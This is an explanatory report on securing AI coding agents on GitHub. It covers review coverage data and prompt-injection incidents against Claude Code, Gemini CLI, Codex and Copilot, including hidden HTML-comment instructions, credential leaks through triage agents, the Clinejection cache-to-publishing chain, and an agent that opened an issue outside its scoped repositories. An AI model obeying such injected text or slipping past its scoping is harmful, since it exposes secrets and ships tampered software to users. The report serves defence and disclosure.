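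The quality of the reviews matters too. Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026) reproduces a GitHub post from November with figures for three versions of Copilot code review. The three versions found 57% to 67% of the real issues in pull requests, and 69% to 75% of their findings were genuine. GitHub estimated the share of issues found by comparing Copilot's comments with problems that people and other agents had identified, so the estimate leaves out bugs that everybody missed. The tests covered ordinary bugs, which are easier to find than changes that someone has disguised.

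The same post explains why several reviewers can be better than one. If each has a probability *p* of finding a bug, at least one of *n* independent reviewers finds it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 60%, two reviewers find it 84% of the time. The formula holds only if the reviewers are independent, and repeated runs of one model aren't, because they share blind spots. GitHub saw diminishing returns after the third run and got better results at the same price by mixing models from different companies. A two-person rule also relies on independence. A second model from another company may provide some of that independence when the aim is to find bugs, but it can't take responsibility for the change.

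### How much human review to expect

These rules can ensure that another person clicked "approve", but whether that person read the code depends on how many pull requests are waiting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

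To estimate how AI tools affect output, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's monthly pull requests after she started using the tools with the change over the same months among developers whose use stayed the same. This design helps separate the effect of the tools from changes that affected the whole company. The company reached its target in April 2026, ten months after the announcement, when developers opened about twice as many pull requests each as in early 2025. He and colleagues attribute a smaller gain, about 1.5 times, to the tools. The company's code review trends as the tools spread lack this kind of comparison, so other changes at the company may have contributed to them.

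| Measure of review | Before the spread of AI tools | April 2026, or the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests labelled as written by AI | Almost none | About 90% |
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three reviews a month, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. Late in the study, the company also began letting AI review and automatic approval handle some pull requests. If 89% of pull requests received human review in early 2025, the number that received none rose about ninefold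 by the end of the study.

As far as the data can show, reviewers did not treat AI-written code more casually than other code. After adjusting for size, pull requests with the AI label were about as likely to receive a human review as others by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. The decline seems to have come from volume and from the company's new review process. The label is imperfect evidence because the researchers could not see how the company applied it, and developers may have given AI safer tasks.

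The decline in review did not bring a visible rise in failures. He and colleagues describe the share of pull requests merged as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. In the one or two weeks after merging AI-written code, pull request authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. If the code had suddenly become much worse, at least one of these measures would probably have shown it.

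These figures can't show that the missing reviews were unnecessary. A high merge rate means little if reviewers have become more lenient. Reverts count only the mistakes that someone noticed and chose to revert, and their share can fall because developers produce more pull requests. At April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer's reverts had grown to 1.4 times their earlier number, and all pull requests to 1.8 times. The share of reverts would therefore fall by about a fifth even though developers were reverting 40% more changes. He and colleagues say that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The measures miss even more of what matters to a security team, because an attacker who hides a flaw in a pull request tries to keep anyone from noticing it.

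The company was also unusual in paying for AI tools without limits and setting a public target for output, so other companies may see less change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI. The rate of human review for pull requests without signs of AI use stayed near 80% from early 2024. For pull requests with such signs, the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the difference disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for much of it. Fewer than 30% of pull requests from contributors the paper calls fleet operators received human review. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so agents can't explain all of the gap.

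*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests that people wrote with AI help were closed without an explicit review. Projects approved AI-assisted work faster and with less scrutiny when it came from contributors with little ownership of the code than when it came from core members. The reverse was true for work done without AI. The paper suggests that the AI-assisted changes may have been easy ones, which would make the lighter review reasonable. Otherwise, projects are reviewing AI-assisted work less carefully when it comes from people they know less well.

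Human approval therefore usefully limits what an agent can do alone, but it cannot be relied on to catch any particular bad change. He et al. recommend that organisations plan their review capacity, set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can skip human approval. For example, a team could let Copilot approve corrections to documentation but require a named engineer to approve changes to workflow files and login code. It could check each month whether those engineers are writing comments or only clicking "approve".

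## Who can steer the agent through triggers and text

A required approval comes at the end of an agent's work, after other people have influenced the agent. Some of them can start it, for instance by assigning it an issue, while others can only write text that it will read. A team can easily list who can start the agent, because GitHub or the agent's runtime checks permissions when someone starts a run. The group that can only write text is usually larger, and in a public repository it includes almost anyone with a GitHub account.

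If Ana assigns a stranger's report about the date field to the agent, the check succeeds because she has write access. A prompt injection in the report would let the stranger steer a run that he could not have started. Nightly runs have the same weakness. No outsider can start them, but the agent reads whatever outsiders have written since the night before.

### What an agent reads and who can write it

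| Text | Who can write it in a public repository | Who can write it in a private repository |
|---|---|---|
| Issue titles, issue bodies and comments | Anyone with a GitHub account, unless maintainers restrict it | Anyone with read access, and any program that copies in messages from outside |
| Pull requests, with their descriptions, commit messages and code | Anyone with a GitHub account, working from a copy of the repository | People with write access, and readers if the organisation lets them make copies |
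| Instruction and configuration files on the main branch | People with write access, and outsiders whose changes a maintainer merges | People with write access, and readers whose changes someone merges |
| Dependencies (libraries the project uses) | Their maintainers, and anyone who takes over a maintainer's account | The same |
| Web pages | Whoever controls the page or can post on it | The same |
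| Tool output, such as test logs or chat messages | Whoever wrote the text that the tool returns | The same |

Making a repository private limits who can write its issues, pull requests and files, but not who can write the libraries and web pages that the agent reads. Mozilla's 0DIN team demonstrated the risk from outside content in June 2026 with a repository that looked clean. According to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk*, routine set-up steps led Anthropic's Claude Code to fetch harmful code from elsewhere and run it on a developer's machine. Someone who read every file in the repository could have missed the danger.

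Instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` tell an agent about a project's conventions, and the agent is meant to obey them. Configuration files can also tell the runtime which MCP servers to start. Tools for developers' own machines usually ask whether to trust a folder before they use its configuration. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* reports that all four tools make trust the default answer, and that Claude Code doesn't ask when it runs on a build server. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, approving a folder also approves every later change to it by any contributor, so a developer's approval in March covers a file that someone else edits in August. Mindgard, a security company, reported this to three vendors in February 2026, and all three closed the reports. Asking again after each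 change would address the problem but annoy developers.

### PromptPwnd

Many of the workflows that researchers have attacked run a triage agent, which sorts new issues by adding labels or asking for missing details. *PromptPwnd* (Daelman) describes how the security company Aikido tested one in the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The workflow put the title and body of each new issue into the agent's prompt, and the agent had a tool for editing issues. The same job held a key for the Gemini service, a Google Cloud token and a GITHUB_TOKEN that could write to issues and pull requests. Working in a private copy with test credentials, the researchers showed that an issue could make the agent publish the Gemini key and the GITHUB_TOKEN in that issue. Anyone who could open an issue in Google's repository could therefore have obtained both credentials.

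Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report, according to Aikido. Daelman describes the same pattern in workflows that use Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's AI Inference, and says it affects at least five Fortune 500 companies. Aikido does not name the companies, and it sells a product that scans for the problem. It had confirmed exploits for only some of the workflows. The figure therefore counts companies with risky workflows and is not evidence that anyone broke into them.

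By default, the GitHub actions for Claude Code and Codex run only when the person who triggers them has write access. The workflow's author can remove this check with a single setting. For an attack on Codex to work, the author would also have to weaken a second protection. Aikido found that once Claude Code's check was removed, an attacker could almost always obtain a privileged GITHUB_TOKEN. This held even when the workflow did not put the issue's text in the prompt, because Claude Code fetched it with its own tools. The Clinejection incident, described in the next section, also began with a triage agent that any GitHub user could trigger.

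### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University, Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong, disclosed an attack they named Comment and Control. It worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that an outsider needed only a pull request title to make Anthropic's agent run commands and reveal credentials in its review or log, and that issue text and comments made Google's agent reveal an API key. Google's agent posted the key where anyone could read it, according to the copy of Guan's post on ThreatCluster.

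Those two agents started automatically when the outsider's text arrived. Copilot started only after someone with write access assigned the issue to it. The attacker hid the instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub does not display, so that person would not have seen them. GitHub had also protected Copilot with a filter on the job's settings, a scan for secrets and a network firewall, but Guan got past all three.

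All three companies confirmed the findings. Anthropic rated its case critical and paid a $100 bounty, Google paid $1,337, and GitHub paid $500 but called the problem a known architectural limitation. securityv0's *The Incident* (2026) reports that none of the findings received a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. VibecodedThis's *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments* adds that the companies published no security advisories. Many security teams rely on CVEs and advisories to learn which tools need attention, so a team could have kept running an affected workflow without warning.

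Guan told SecurityWeek that Google responded by adding protective instructions to the prompt, and Anthropic by blocking one command. He thought neither change addressed the main problem, because the agents still had broad tools in a job that also held secrets and read strangers' text. He infers from the design that the method still works against Anthropic's agent, but he had not attempted a full attack after the fix. In June, Microsoft (2026) reported that Claude Code's GitHub Action could expose a workflow's secrets when it processed untrusted content.

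### Novee's findings at Black Hat

Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. He tested the vendors' own repositories because, according to an attendee's notes, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, nobody could claim that these companies did not know how agents work. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the agents ran in their default configurations, so customers who kept the defaults may have had the same weaknesses.

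With Claude Code, text in a GitHub issue let an attacker run code on Anthropic's build machine and steal GitHub and Anthropic credentials. With Gemini CLI, Meged bypassed the limits on which commands the agent could run and obtained credentials that could have let an attacker tamper with software sent to users. With Codex, an early stage of a workflow could change `AGENTS.md`, and later stages followed the changed file as instructions because it was in the workspace, without checking who had changed it. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, calls these "trust-handoff failures".

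The two CVEs connected with this work both cover less than the attacks shown at the conference. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the record for CVE-2026-54316, describes a way for data to leave the agent's environment. Claude Code's web tool pre-approved an entire website, including pages that outsiders control. To use this route reliably, an attacker first had to get text into the agent's context. Underhill links the CVE to an attack that runs the attacker's code, but the record does not cover that code execution.

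According to MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), the program that launches Gemini CLI mishandled a configuration file from the repository (CVE-2026-12537). An attacker who could supply that file could run code on the host machine before the agent's protective container had started, so the attack did not require the model to follow anyone's text. The record credits Meged and Devansh Batham.

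### Model failures and software flaws

| Finding | What went wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| PromptPwnd | The model followed an outsider's issue in a job with secrets and writing tools | Model failure, which the workflow's permissions made harmful |
| Comment and Control | The models followed outsiders' titles, issues and comments; Copilot's extra defences did not stop the leak | Model failure, with gaps in the runtime's defences |
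| Claude Code, CVE-2026-54316 | The runtime approved too much of a website | Software flaw that an attacker reaches through a model failure |
| Gemini CLI, CVE-2026-12537 | The launcher did not properly check a file | Ordinary software flaw |
| Codex workflow | Later stages trusted a file that an earlier stage could change | Model failure, which the workflow's design made persistent |

Teams can fix ordinary software flaws by updating. Anthropic closed the route in Claude Code 2.1.163, and Google fixed the launcher in Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and version 0.1.22 of its GitHub action. No update fixes prompt injection, so a team has to limit it by changing what the agent reads or what it can do.

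The two CVEs also differ in severity. The Claude Code flaw scores 6.0 out of 10 on the CVSS scale because it exposes information and depends on particular conditions. The Gemini CLI flaw scores 10.0 because an attacker needed no permissions or help from a user and could take full control. When the US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed the flaws in June, it recorded no known exploitation of either. According to OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), Google published its advisory for Gemini CLI on 24 April. The CVE record appeared two months later, so a team that waited for it would have learned of the flaw that much later.

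### Limiting who can start the agent and what it sees

Copilot cloud agent's write-access rule stops a stranger from starting a run at will, so a person has usually looked at the issue first. The rule doesn't block injected text that an authorised person passes on without noticing it, or that the agent finds later. Automations need a separate check because no person starts each run. By default they ignore events from users without write access, but an administrator can choose to allow those events. GitHub warns that untrusted text may then become part of the prompt, and tells administrators to choose exactly which tools the automation can use.

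The check itself can also be faulty. GMO Flatt Security found that one mode of Claude Code's GitHub Action confirmed that a human user had started the run, but another mode did not, so an attacker could start workflows that should have been closed to outsiders. This ordinary software flaw gave an attacker the chance to exploit a model failure. A reviewer should therefore try to start the agent from an account without write access, and repeat the test for every event that can trigger it.

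GitHub removes hidden characters and HTML comments from issues and comments before passing them to Copilot. The agent should therefore receive the same text that Ana sees, so she can judge an issue by reading it. Visible instructions still get through, and Ana may miss one in a long error log. The filter applies to what users write to Copilot on GitHub, so a team shouldn't assume that it also cleans web pages or library files. Guan's attack on Copilot used an HTML comment, so the filter is worth testing as well.

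GitHub also withholds from Copilot any comment by a user without write access. After Ana assigns the date-field issue, a stranger can't redirect the work by adding a comment. But the stranger's original issue still reaches the agent, because it is the task Ana assigned. Text from a stranger can also get through if a colleague quotes it in a comment. The rule removes useful information as well. If the person who reported the fault comments that it happens only in leap years, Copilot won't receive that detail unless someone with write access repeats it.

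### Integrity filtering

GitHub Agentic Workflows offers a more flexible version of this rule. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a mechanism that hides repository content from an agent according to who wrote it and whether a maintainer has vetted it. It does not try to recognise malicious text, because attackers can rephrase an instruction until a detector misses it. The levels, from most to least trusted, are:

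- `merged`: merged pull requests and commits on the default branch.
- `approved`: content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories.
- `unapproved`: content from contributors, including first-time contributors.
- `none`: content from anonymous users and first-time users with no history.
- `blocked`: content from users whom the maintainers have blocked.

A workflow's author sets a minimum level, and the agent's GitHub tools return only content at or above that level. The filter can only narrow what the agent's token allows it to read.

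The author's relationship to the repository sets an item's starting level, which maintainers can change. A list of trusted users and bots, an approval label or an endorsing reaction can raise the item to `approved`. A disapproving reaction overrides all of these and lowers the item to a set level, which is `none` by default. Blocking the author overrides everything else. The table applies these rules to a thread about the date field in a public repository, with a minimum level of `approved`.

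| Item in the thread | Starting level | What maintainers do | Final level | Can the agent read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first-time user reports the fault | `none` | Ana adds an approval label | `approved` | Yes |
| A past contributor suggests a cause | `unapproved` | Nothing | `unapproved` | No |
| Ana, a member, gives the correct date | `approved` | Nothing | `approved` | Yes |
| Another first-time user explains how to reproduce the fault | `none` | Ana adds a thumbs-up | `approved` | Yes |
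| A past contributor proposes a different date library | `unapproved` | Ana adds a thumbs-up, and another maintainer a thumbs-down | `none` | No |
| A blocked user posts a repair | `blocked` | Ana adds a thumbs-up by mistake | `blocked` | No |

Without Ana's label, the agent would see her comment but not the report she was answering. If the team lowered the minimum to `unapproved`, the agent could also read the suggested cause. At `merged`, it could read nothing in the thread. GitHub Next recommends `merged` for agents that review or refactor code. This suits refactoring, but an agent that reviews open pull requests could not read them through its filtered tools, because they have not been merged yet.

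The mechanism is based on decentralised information flow control, a model in which data and agents each carry a set of secrecy tags, *S*, and a set of integrity tags, *I*. An agent *a* may read an item *x* only if *S*(*x*) ⊆ *S*(*a*) and *I*(*x*) ⊇ *I*(*a*), where *I*(*a*) is the minimum integrity the agent requires. Writing reverses both relations. Integrity levels could be expressed as sets by giving a merged commit the tags {unapproved, approved, merged} and a past contributor's comment only {unapproved}. An agent that requires {unapproved, approved} could then read the commit but not the comment.

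One component, called a guard, contains the GitHub-specific logic and assigns the tags. A second component only compares the sets of tags, so GitHub can add a new source of text, such as Slack, by writing a new guard. GitHub tracks secrecy tags but does not yet enforce them, so integrity filtering can't stop an agent from copying private text into a public repository.

The filter's levels describe where text came from, so harmful text can still have a high level. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the attacker's comments count as `approved`. A maintainer can also endorse an issue without spotting an injection in it, or merge a file that contains one. The `unapproved` level is easier to reach, since an outsider can become a contributor by getting one small correction merged. A team should test whether a label still counts after the author edits the issue, because the agent might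 then read text nobody approved.

Trusted bots can pass on text written by other people. GitHub's built-in list includes Dependabot, which proposes library updates and often quotes their release notes in its pull requests. The agent may therefore read text by a library's maintainers at the `approved` level. Copilot is also on the list, so if it repeats a stranger's sentence in a comment, that comment counts as `approved` too.

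In a private repository, a minimum of `approved` hides only what maintainers have blocked or marked down, because all content there starts at `approved`. An issue from Ben, who can only read `website`, starts at the same level as one from Ana. If a help-desk program copies customers' emails into private issues, those emails are `approved` too. The team then has to control what the program copies or assume that customers can steer the agent.

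### The cost for a triage agent

A triage agent sorts reports from people the project doesn't know. If its minimum level is `approved`, it can't read those reports until a maintainer labels them, by which time the maintainer has done much of the sorting. GitHub Next suggests `unapproved` for triage, which lets the agent read issues from regular contributors but not from first-time accounts with no history. In a popular project, many useful bug reports may come from those accounts.

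A team can check the filter's logs to see how much the project loses. GitHub Agentic Workflows records each item it hides and counts them by tool and user. GitHub Next suggests starting at `approved`, reading those records and then adjusting the level. If most of the hidden items are genuine bug reports, the team can lower the minimum to `none` so that the agent can read them. The team should then assume that any stranger can steer the agent, and give the agent only permissions that a stranger could do little harm with, such as choosing from a fixed set of labels.

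## What the agent can reach beyond its declared permissions

The maintainers of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool, ran a triage agent that any stranger could steer. The agent's token could read the repository and write to issues, but it could not change the code. An attacker who steered the agent could still have obtained the credentials for publishing Cline, because another workflow reused files that the agent's job could alter. Reviewing the token's permissions one by one would not have revealed this risk.

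An agent's declared permissions are those written in its token, app settings or workflow file. Its effective authority is everything it can bring about, directly or through other systems that act on what it writes. This authority can be broader or narrower than the declared permissions. The maker of the coding tool Cursor explains in a forum thread, *Cursor GitHub App Does Not Have Issue View or Create Permissions*, that its app requests broad permissions, which customers see in the installation settings, but that the token it creates for its cloud agent is narrower and does not cover issues. A reviewer therefore needs to examine the token the agent receives, and then find out who or what acts on the agent's output.

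### Effective authority as a closure

To work out an agent's effective authority, a reviewer starts with what the agent can write and adds every process that consumes any of it. She then adds those processes' permissions, looks for processes that consume what those permissions can write, and repeats until a round adds nothing new. Mathematicians call the result a closure. If *P*(*x*) is the set of permissions that *x* holds and *a* is the agent, then:

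*E*₀ = *P*(*a*)

*E*ₙ₊₁ = *E*ₙ ∪ all *P*(*y*) where *y* consumes something that *E*ₙ allows its holder to write

The effective authority is the first *E*ₙ that equals *E*ₙ₊₁. The calculation always ends, because every round except the last adds at least one process and an organisation has finitely many.

Suppose the company that owns `website` has an agent that corrects the shop's help pages.

| Node | What it consumes | What it can write | When it joins |
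|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Issues and code in `website` | A branch of `website` | Start |
| Test job | Code on new branches, which it runs | A folder of built files that other jobs reuse | Round 1 |
| Packaging job | The folder of built files | The company's package store | Round 2 |
| Deployment service | The newest package in the store | The live shop | Round 3 |

A fourth round adds nothing, so the calculation ends there. The agent's token lets it write to one repository, but its effective authority includes the live shop, where customers enter their card details. If the packaging job built its own files from the main branch, the closure would stop at the test job and its folder. The agent's code could then reach the shop only after someone merged it, and the team could require a person to approve the merge.

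This calculation treats every consumer as if it handed the agent all its permissions. That is accurate for a test job that runs the agent's code, but too pessimistic for a job that only counts the lines in a file or accepts only labels from a fixed set. A reviewer can first include every link, then remove those where a check would hold even if the agent's output were hostile. People can be links too, because a command that an engineer copies from the agent's comment into her terminal runs with her permissions.

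Files an agent writes remain after its token expires, so a file in the shared folder is still there when the packaging job starts that night. A process's permissions include everything its credentials allow, even if its own code uses only part of that. If a job publishes test versions but its token also allows publishing final versions, the closure should include the job with both rights.

### Clinejection

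*Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), by the security researcher Adnan Khan, describes the weakness in Cline's workflows. The maintainers had added the triage workflow on 21 December 2025. It ran Claude Code on each new issue, whoever had opened it, and let the agent run commands, edit files and use the web. The job's only secret was the Anthropic API key.

| What joins the closure | Why |
|---|---|
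| Reading code, writing issues, running commands, the Anthropic key | The workflow gave these to the agent |
| The build cache, a store of downloaded libraries | Every workflow in a repository can use its cache, and those on the default branch share one part of it |
| The nightly release workflow | It reused libraries from the shared cache |
| Three publishing credentials | The nightly workflow held them |
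| Production releases | The same credentials could publish them |
| Users' computers | The extension runs with its user's permissions, and many copies update automatically |

Cline's production release workflow did not use the cache, so a reviewer who checked only that workflow would have found nothing wrong. But the credentials for nightly releases could also publish production releases. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, two stores for editor extensions, tie a publishing token to the publisher rather than to one extension, so the nightly extension's token also worked for the main one. npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, can limit a token to one package, but Cline published the nightly and production versions of its command-line tool under the same package name.

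Cline told Khan that requiring a maintainer's approval for production releases had reduced the exposure. But the approval protected only the release workflow, and someone with the token could publish directly without running it.

The cache also shows how an attacker may get around a missing permission. Nobody can overwrite an existing cache entry, and the triage agent's token could not delete one. Khan nevertheless concluded that an attacker could get entries replaced, because GitHub automatically removes old ones when the cache exceeds its size limit.

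### From the first report to the unauthorised release

*Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the maintainers' account. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reports a separate investigation of the attacker, which used GitHub's public archives. The table combines dates from both with Khan's.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | The maintainers add the triage workflow |
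| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the weakness privately through GitHub and by email |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries three more times and gets no substantive reply |
| 28 January | An unknown account opens an issue containing a prompt injection, according to Bargury |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release jobs fail in an unusual way |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings; the maintainers remove the workflow within 30 minutes and start replacing credentials |
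| 10 February | An anonymous person claims to hold working npm and OpenVSX credentials; Khan tells Cline |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old publishing credentials |
| 17 February | Someone uses the old npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool |

Cline's statement of 11 February was wrong about npm. According to Rizwan, the maintainers had deleted the wrong token. They then checked npm's management page for the organisation, which listed no active tokens because it did not show the exposed one. They now test whether a revoked credential still works. The anonymous warning had given them a reason to do this a week before the attack, and Cline later told Khan that it should have investigated more carefully.

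The unauthorised version, 2.3.0, differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added step that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent that users had not asked for. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of the official advisory, dates the release to 3:26 a.m. Pacific time. The maintainers published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated 2.3.0 seven minutes later. The Hacker News (2026) reports that everyone who installed 2.3.0 in those eight hours was affected, but users of the editor extensions were not.

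The advisory rates the severity as low, while Bargury objects that it could hardly have been higher. The low rating fits the little harm that the added step did, but whoever held the token could have made that step run any code on the users' machines. A permission review has to go by what the token allowed.

### What is known about the attack

Khan demonstrated only the first step of the attack. He got the agent to run outside code in every attempt, using a copy of the repository and his own API key. He inferred the remaining steps from Cline's workflow files, and had already used the same kind of cache attack in reports to other projects. The failed nightly jobs left a trace typical of a research tool he had published, which suggested that someone had tampered with the cache. Khan could not tell whether that person had entered through the triage agent.

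The maintainers confirmed the workflow's settings, the shared cache and the route to the credentials. They also confirmed that someone had used a compromised npm token to publish version 2.3.0. But Rizwan describes the route as one an attacker could have taken, and he does not explain how this attacker obtained the token. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen.

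The usual story about the attacker is therefore plausible but unproven. Bargury found that the account behind the January issue had copied a prompt injection from Khan's test repository, which Khan says was public at the time. Bargury concludes with high confidence that the account's owner stole the credentials and later published the release. He thinks this person was probably looking for bug bounties, because the same account had tried to attack a test repository belonging to the software company New Relic. The archives show that someone tried the attack 12 days before Khan's article appeared, but they do not show that the token was stolen or that the person who opened the issue also published the release three weeks later.

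Prompt injection likely caused a real supply-chain attack, but this is unproven. That uncertainty matters little for the permissions review, because the route existed whether or not this attacker used it.

### Where Cline could have cut the chain

Rizwan reports that the token's limits kept the triage job from pushing code and that an audit found no unauthorised commits. The attacker could still use the publishing token to release a modified package without changing the source code.

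Cline's JetBrains plugin was never in the closure, because its code and publishing credentials belonged to a separate repository. Khan recommended a similar separation for nightly releases, giving them their own package names and credentials. An attacker who got past every earlier defence could then have published a harmful nightly version but not a production one.

The maintainers blocked the attack at an earlier stage by removing the triage workflow and no longer using the cache in any workflow that holds publishing credentials. They also replaced the long-lived npm token with OIDC, which lets npm accept a release from a particular GitHub workflow without a stored token. This prevents anyone from stealing a token in January and using it in February. OIDC alone would not protect against code that runs inside the publishing workflow, so keeping the cache out of that workflow is still necessary.

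Plate (2026), writing for the security company Endor Labs, infers from the package's metadata that the attacker used a long-lived token to bypass a trusted publishing process the maintainers had already set up. If so, the safer process offered no protection as long as the old token worked. A reviewer who maps an agent's effective authority should include credentials that a team has replaced but not revoked.

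### The limits of a GitHub App's scope

Cline's agent used a workflow's GITHUB_TOKEN, but Pyry Haulos also found gaps in the scoping of a GitHub App limited to a short list of repositories. Haulos develops Airut, a system that lets people give Claude Code tasks by email or Slack. His *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access* describes a nightly test in which Claude tried to break out of Airut's protections. Claude's installation token covered two repositories, and a proxy program that checked the agent's network requests was meant to enforce the same limit. Claude still created an issue in a third, public repository.

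Claude first blamed the app's organisation-wide installation. Haulos rejects this explanation because he had limited the token to two repositories. He attributes the result to a general GitHub rule that any authenticated user, including an app, may open issues in any public repository. The proxy did not block the request because it could not identify the target repository from the URL.

GitHub's documentation supports part of this explanation. *REST API endpoints for issues* confirms that any user who can read a repository can create an issue there, and anyone can read a public repository. An app's token also needs write permission for issues. GitHub also confirms that apps acting for a user can read public resources without any declared permission. But the documentation describes repository permissions as covering repositories owned by the account that installed the app, and it mentions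 no exception for opening issues elsewhere.

Haulos's test does not settle the question either, because all three repositories belonged to the same organisation. It shows that the list of repositories did not exclude a public repository there. His broader claim, that an app can write to public repositories anywhere on GitHub, would need a test in another organisation, which a team can run with two accounts of its own.

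The risk of a leak is greatest for an agent that can also read private code. If the agent never needs to open issues, the team can withhold permission to write them. Otherwise, something between the agent and GitHub has to check each request. Airut's proxy now rejects requests for repositories outside the token's list, and it can also forbid particular operations, such as creating issues. Haulos himself thinks leaks through public issues are probably not the most urgent gap for most teams.

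His second finding concerns workflows that run the agent's code on a machine with open network access and the repository's secrets. An app without GitHub's `workflows` permission should not be able to add a new workflow, but an existing workflow may still run a test or build script that the agent has changed. This is the first link in the four-node example, and Copilot cloud agent pauses there until a person approves the workflow run.

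Haulos considers personal access tokens even worse, because a token's holder may be able to create a public repository and copy private code into it. GitHub has a separate permission for apps to create repositories, which a coding agent rarely needs. Haulos does not distinguish between classic and fine-grained personal tokens, but his warning probably applies mainly to classic tokens, which have broad scopes.

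### Least autonomy

An organisation with many agents has more links between agents to trace, since one agent may read what another writes or approve what another requests. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that least privilege is necessary for such systems but not sufficient. One reason is gatekeeping, where an agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access. The other is composition, where an agent's reach depends partly on what other agents it can influence are able to do.

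The theory starts by measuring how far apart two actions are within an organisation. Parisel arranges the organisation's resources in a tree, with the whole organisation at the top and individual resources at the ends of the branches. The distance between actions *a* and *b* on different resources, which he calls the blast radius, is:

*d*(*a*, *b*) = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

Here *D* is the depth of the lowest point in the tree that has both resources beneath it. The multiplier *F* ranges from 1 to 2 and rises with the sensitivity of the resources. The distance is therefore small between actions within one team and large between actions in different divisions. Two actions on the same resource have distance 0.

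Parisel then defines how one agent, *U*, can influence another, *V*:

- **Meeting:** *U* meets *V* if *U* can write a resource that *V* can read, or if the two can communicate directly. Direct communication counts in both directions, because a reply can also carry influence.
- **Influence potential, Φ(*U* → *V*):** if they meet through a resource, this is the largest distance between anything *U* can write and anything *V* can read. If they communicate directly, it is the largest distance between any action of *U* and any action of *V*. If both apply, the larger value counts.
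- **Influence graph, *G*(θ):** an arrow runs from *U* to *V* if they meet and Φ(*U* → *V*) ≥ θ, a threshold that the organisation chooses.
- **Effective autonomy:** this is the set of all actions available to *U* and to every agent that *U* can reach by following arrows.

Effective autonomy is a closure like the one in the four-node example, except that its nodes are agents and it ignores links below the threshold. It is a worst case, and Parisel does not claim that *U* can command every agent it reaches.

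He adds a gating relation, in which *U* gates *V* if *U*'s approval can release something that *V* can access. Two agents fail his collusion test if any of these conditions holds: *U* gates *V* and can also influence it; *U* gates *V*, but *V* can influence *U*'s decision; or *U* can influence *V* and their combined reach covers two areas that the organisation wants to keep separate. He uses "collusion" to describe a configuration, so the agents need not intend anything.

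A system satisfies least autonomy if no agent's effective autonomy contains two actions further apart than a set limit τ, the organisation has explicitly allowed every arrow in the graph, and every pair of agents passes the collusion test.

In one of Parisel's examples, one agent requests the release of a resource and another approves the request. The requester writes evidence to a queue that the approver reads. The requester can also write a risk report in the finance department, and the approver can read a deployment policy in engineering. The lowest point above both departments has depth 1, and *F* is 1.75, so the influence potential is 1.75 × 2^−3 = 0.21875. This equals the example's threshold, so the graph has an arrow from requester to approver. Each agent stays within the individual limit of 0.5, but the pair fails because the requester can influence the decision on its own request.

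The same arrangement occurs on GitHub when one agent writes a pull request and another approves it. A review of each agent's permissions might find no problem, since the first cannot approve changes and the second cannot write code. But the second agent reads the first's text and code, so a prompt injection could pass between them. Its approval is therefore weaker evidence than one would expect from a separate identity.

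The idea that permissions combine is much older than AI agents. Parisel cites Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's 1976 work on whether a principal can acquire a right it does not yet have, and later research that uses graphs to trace attacks through networks. He adds to least privilege a way to apply these ideas to agents that influence each other through shared files and messages, with an explicit test for approvals.

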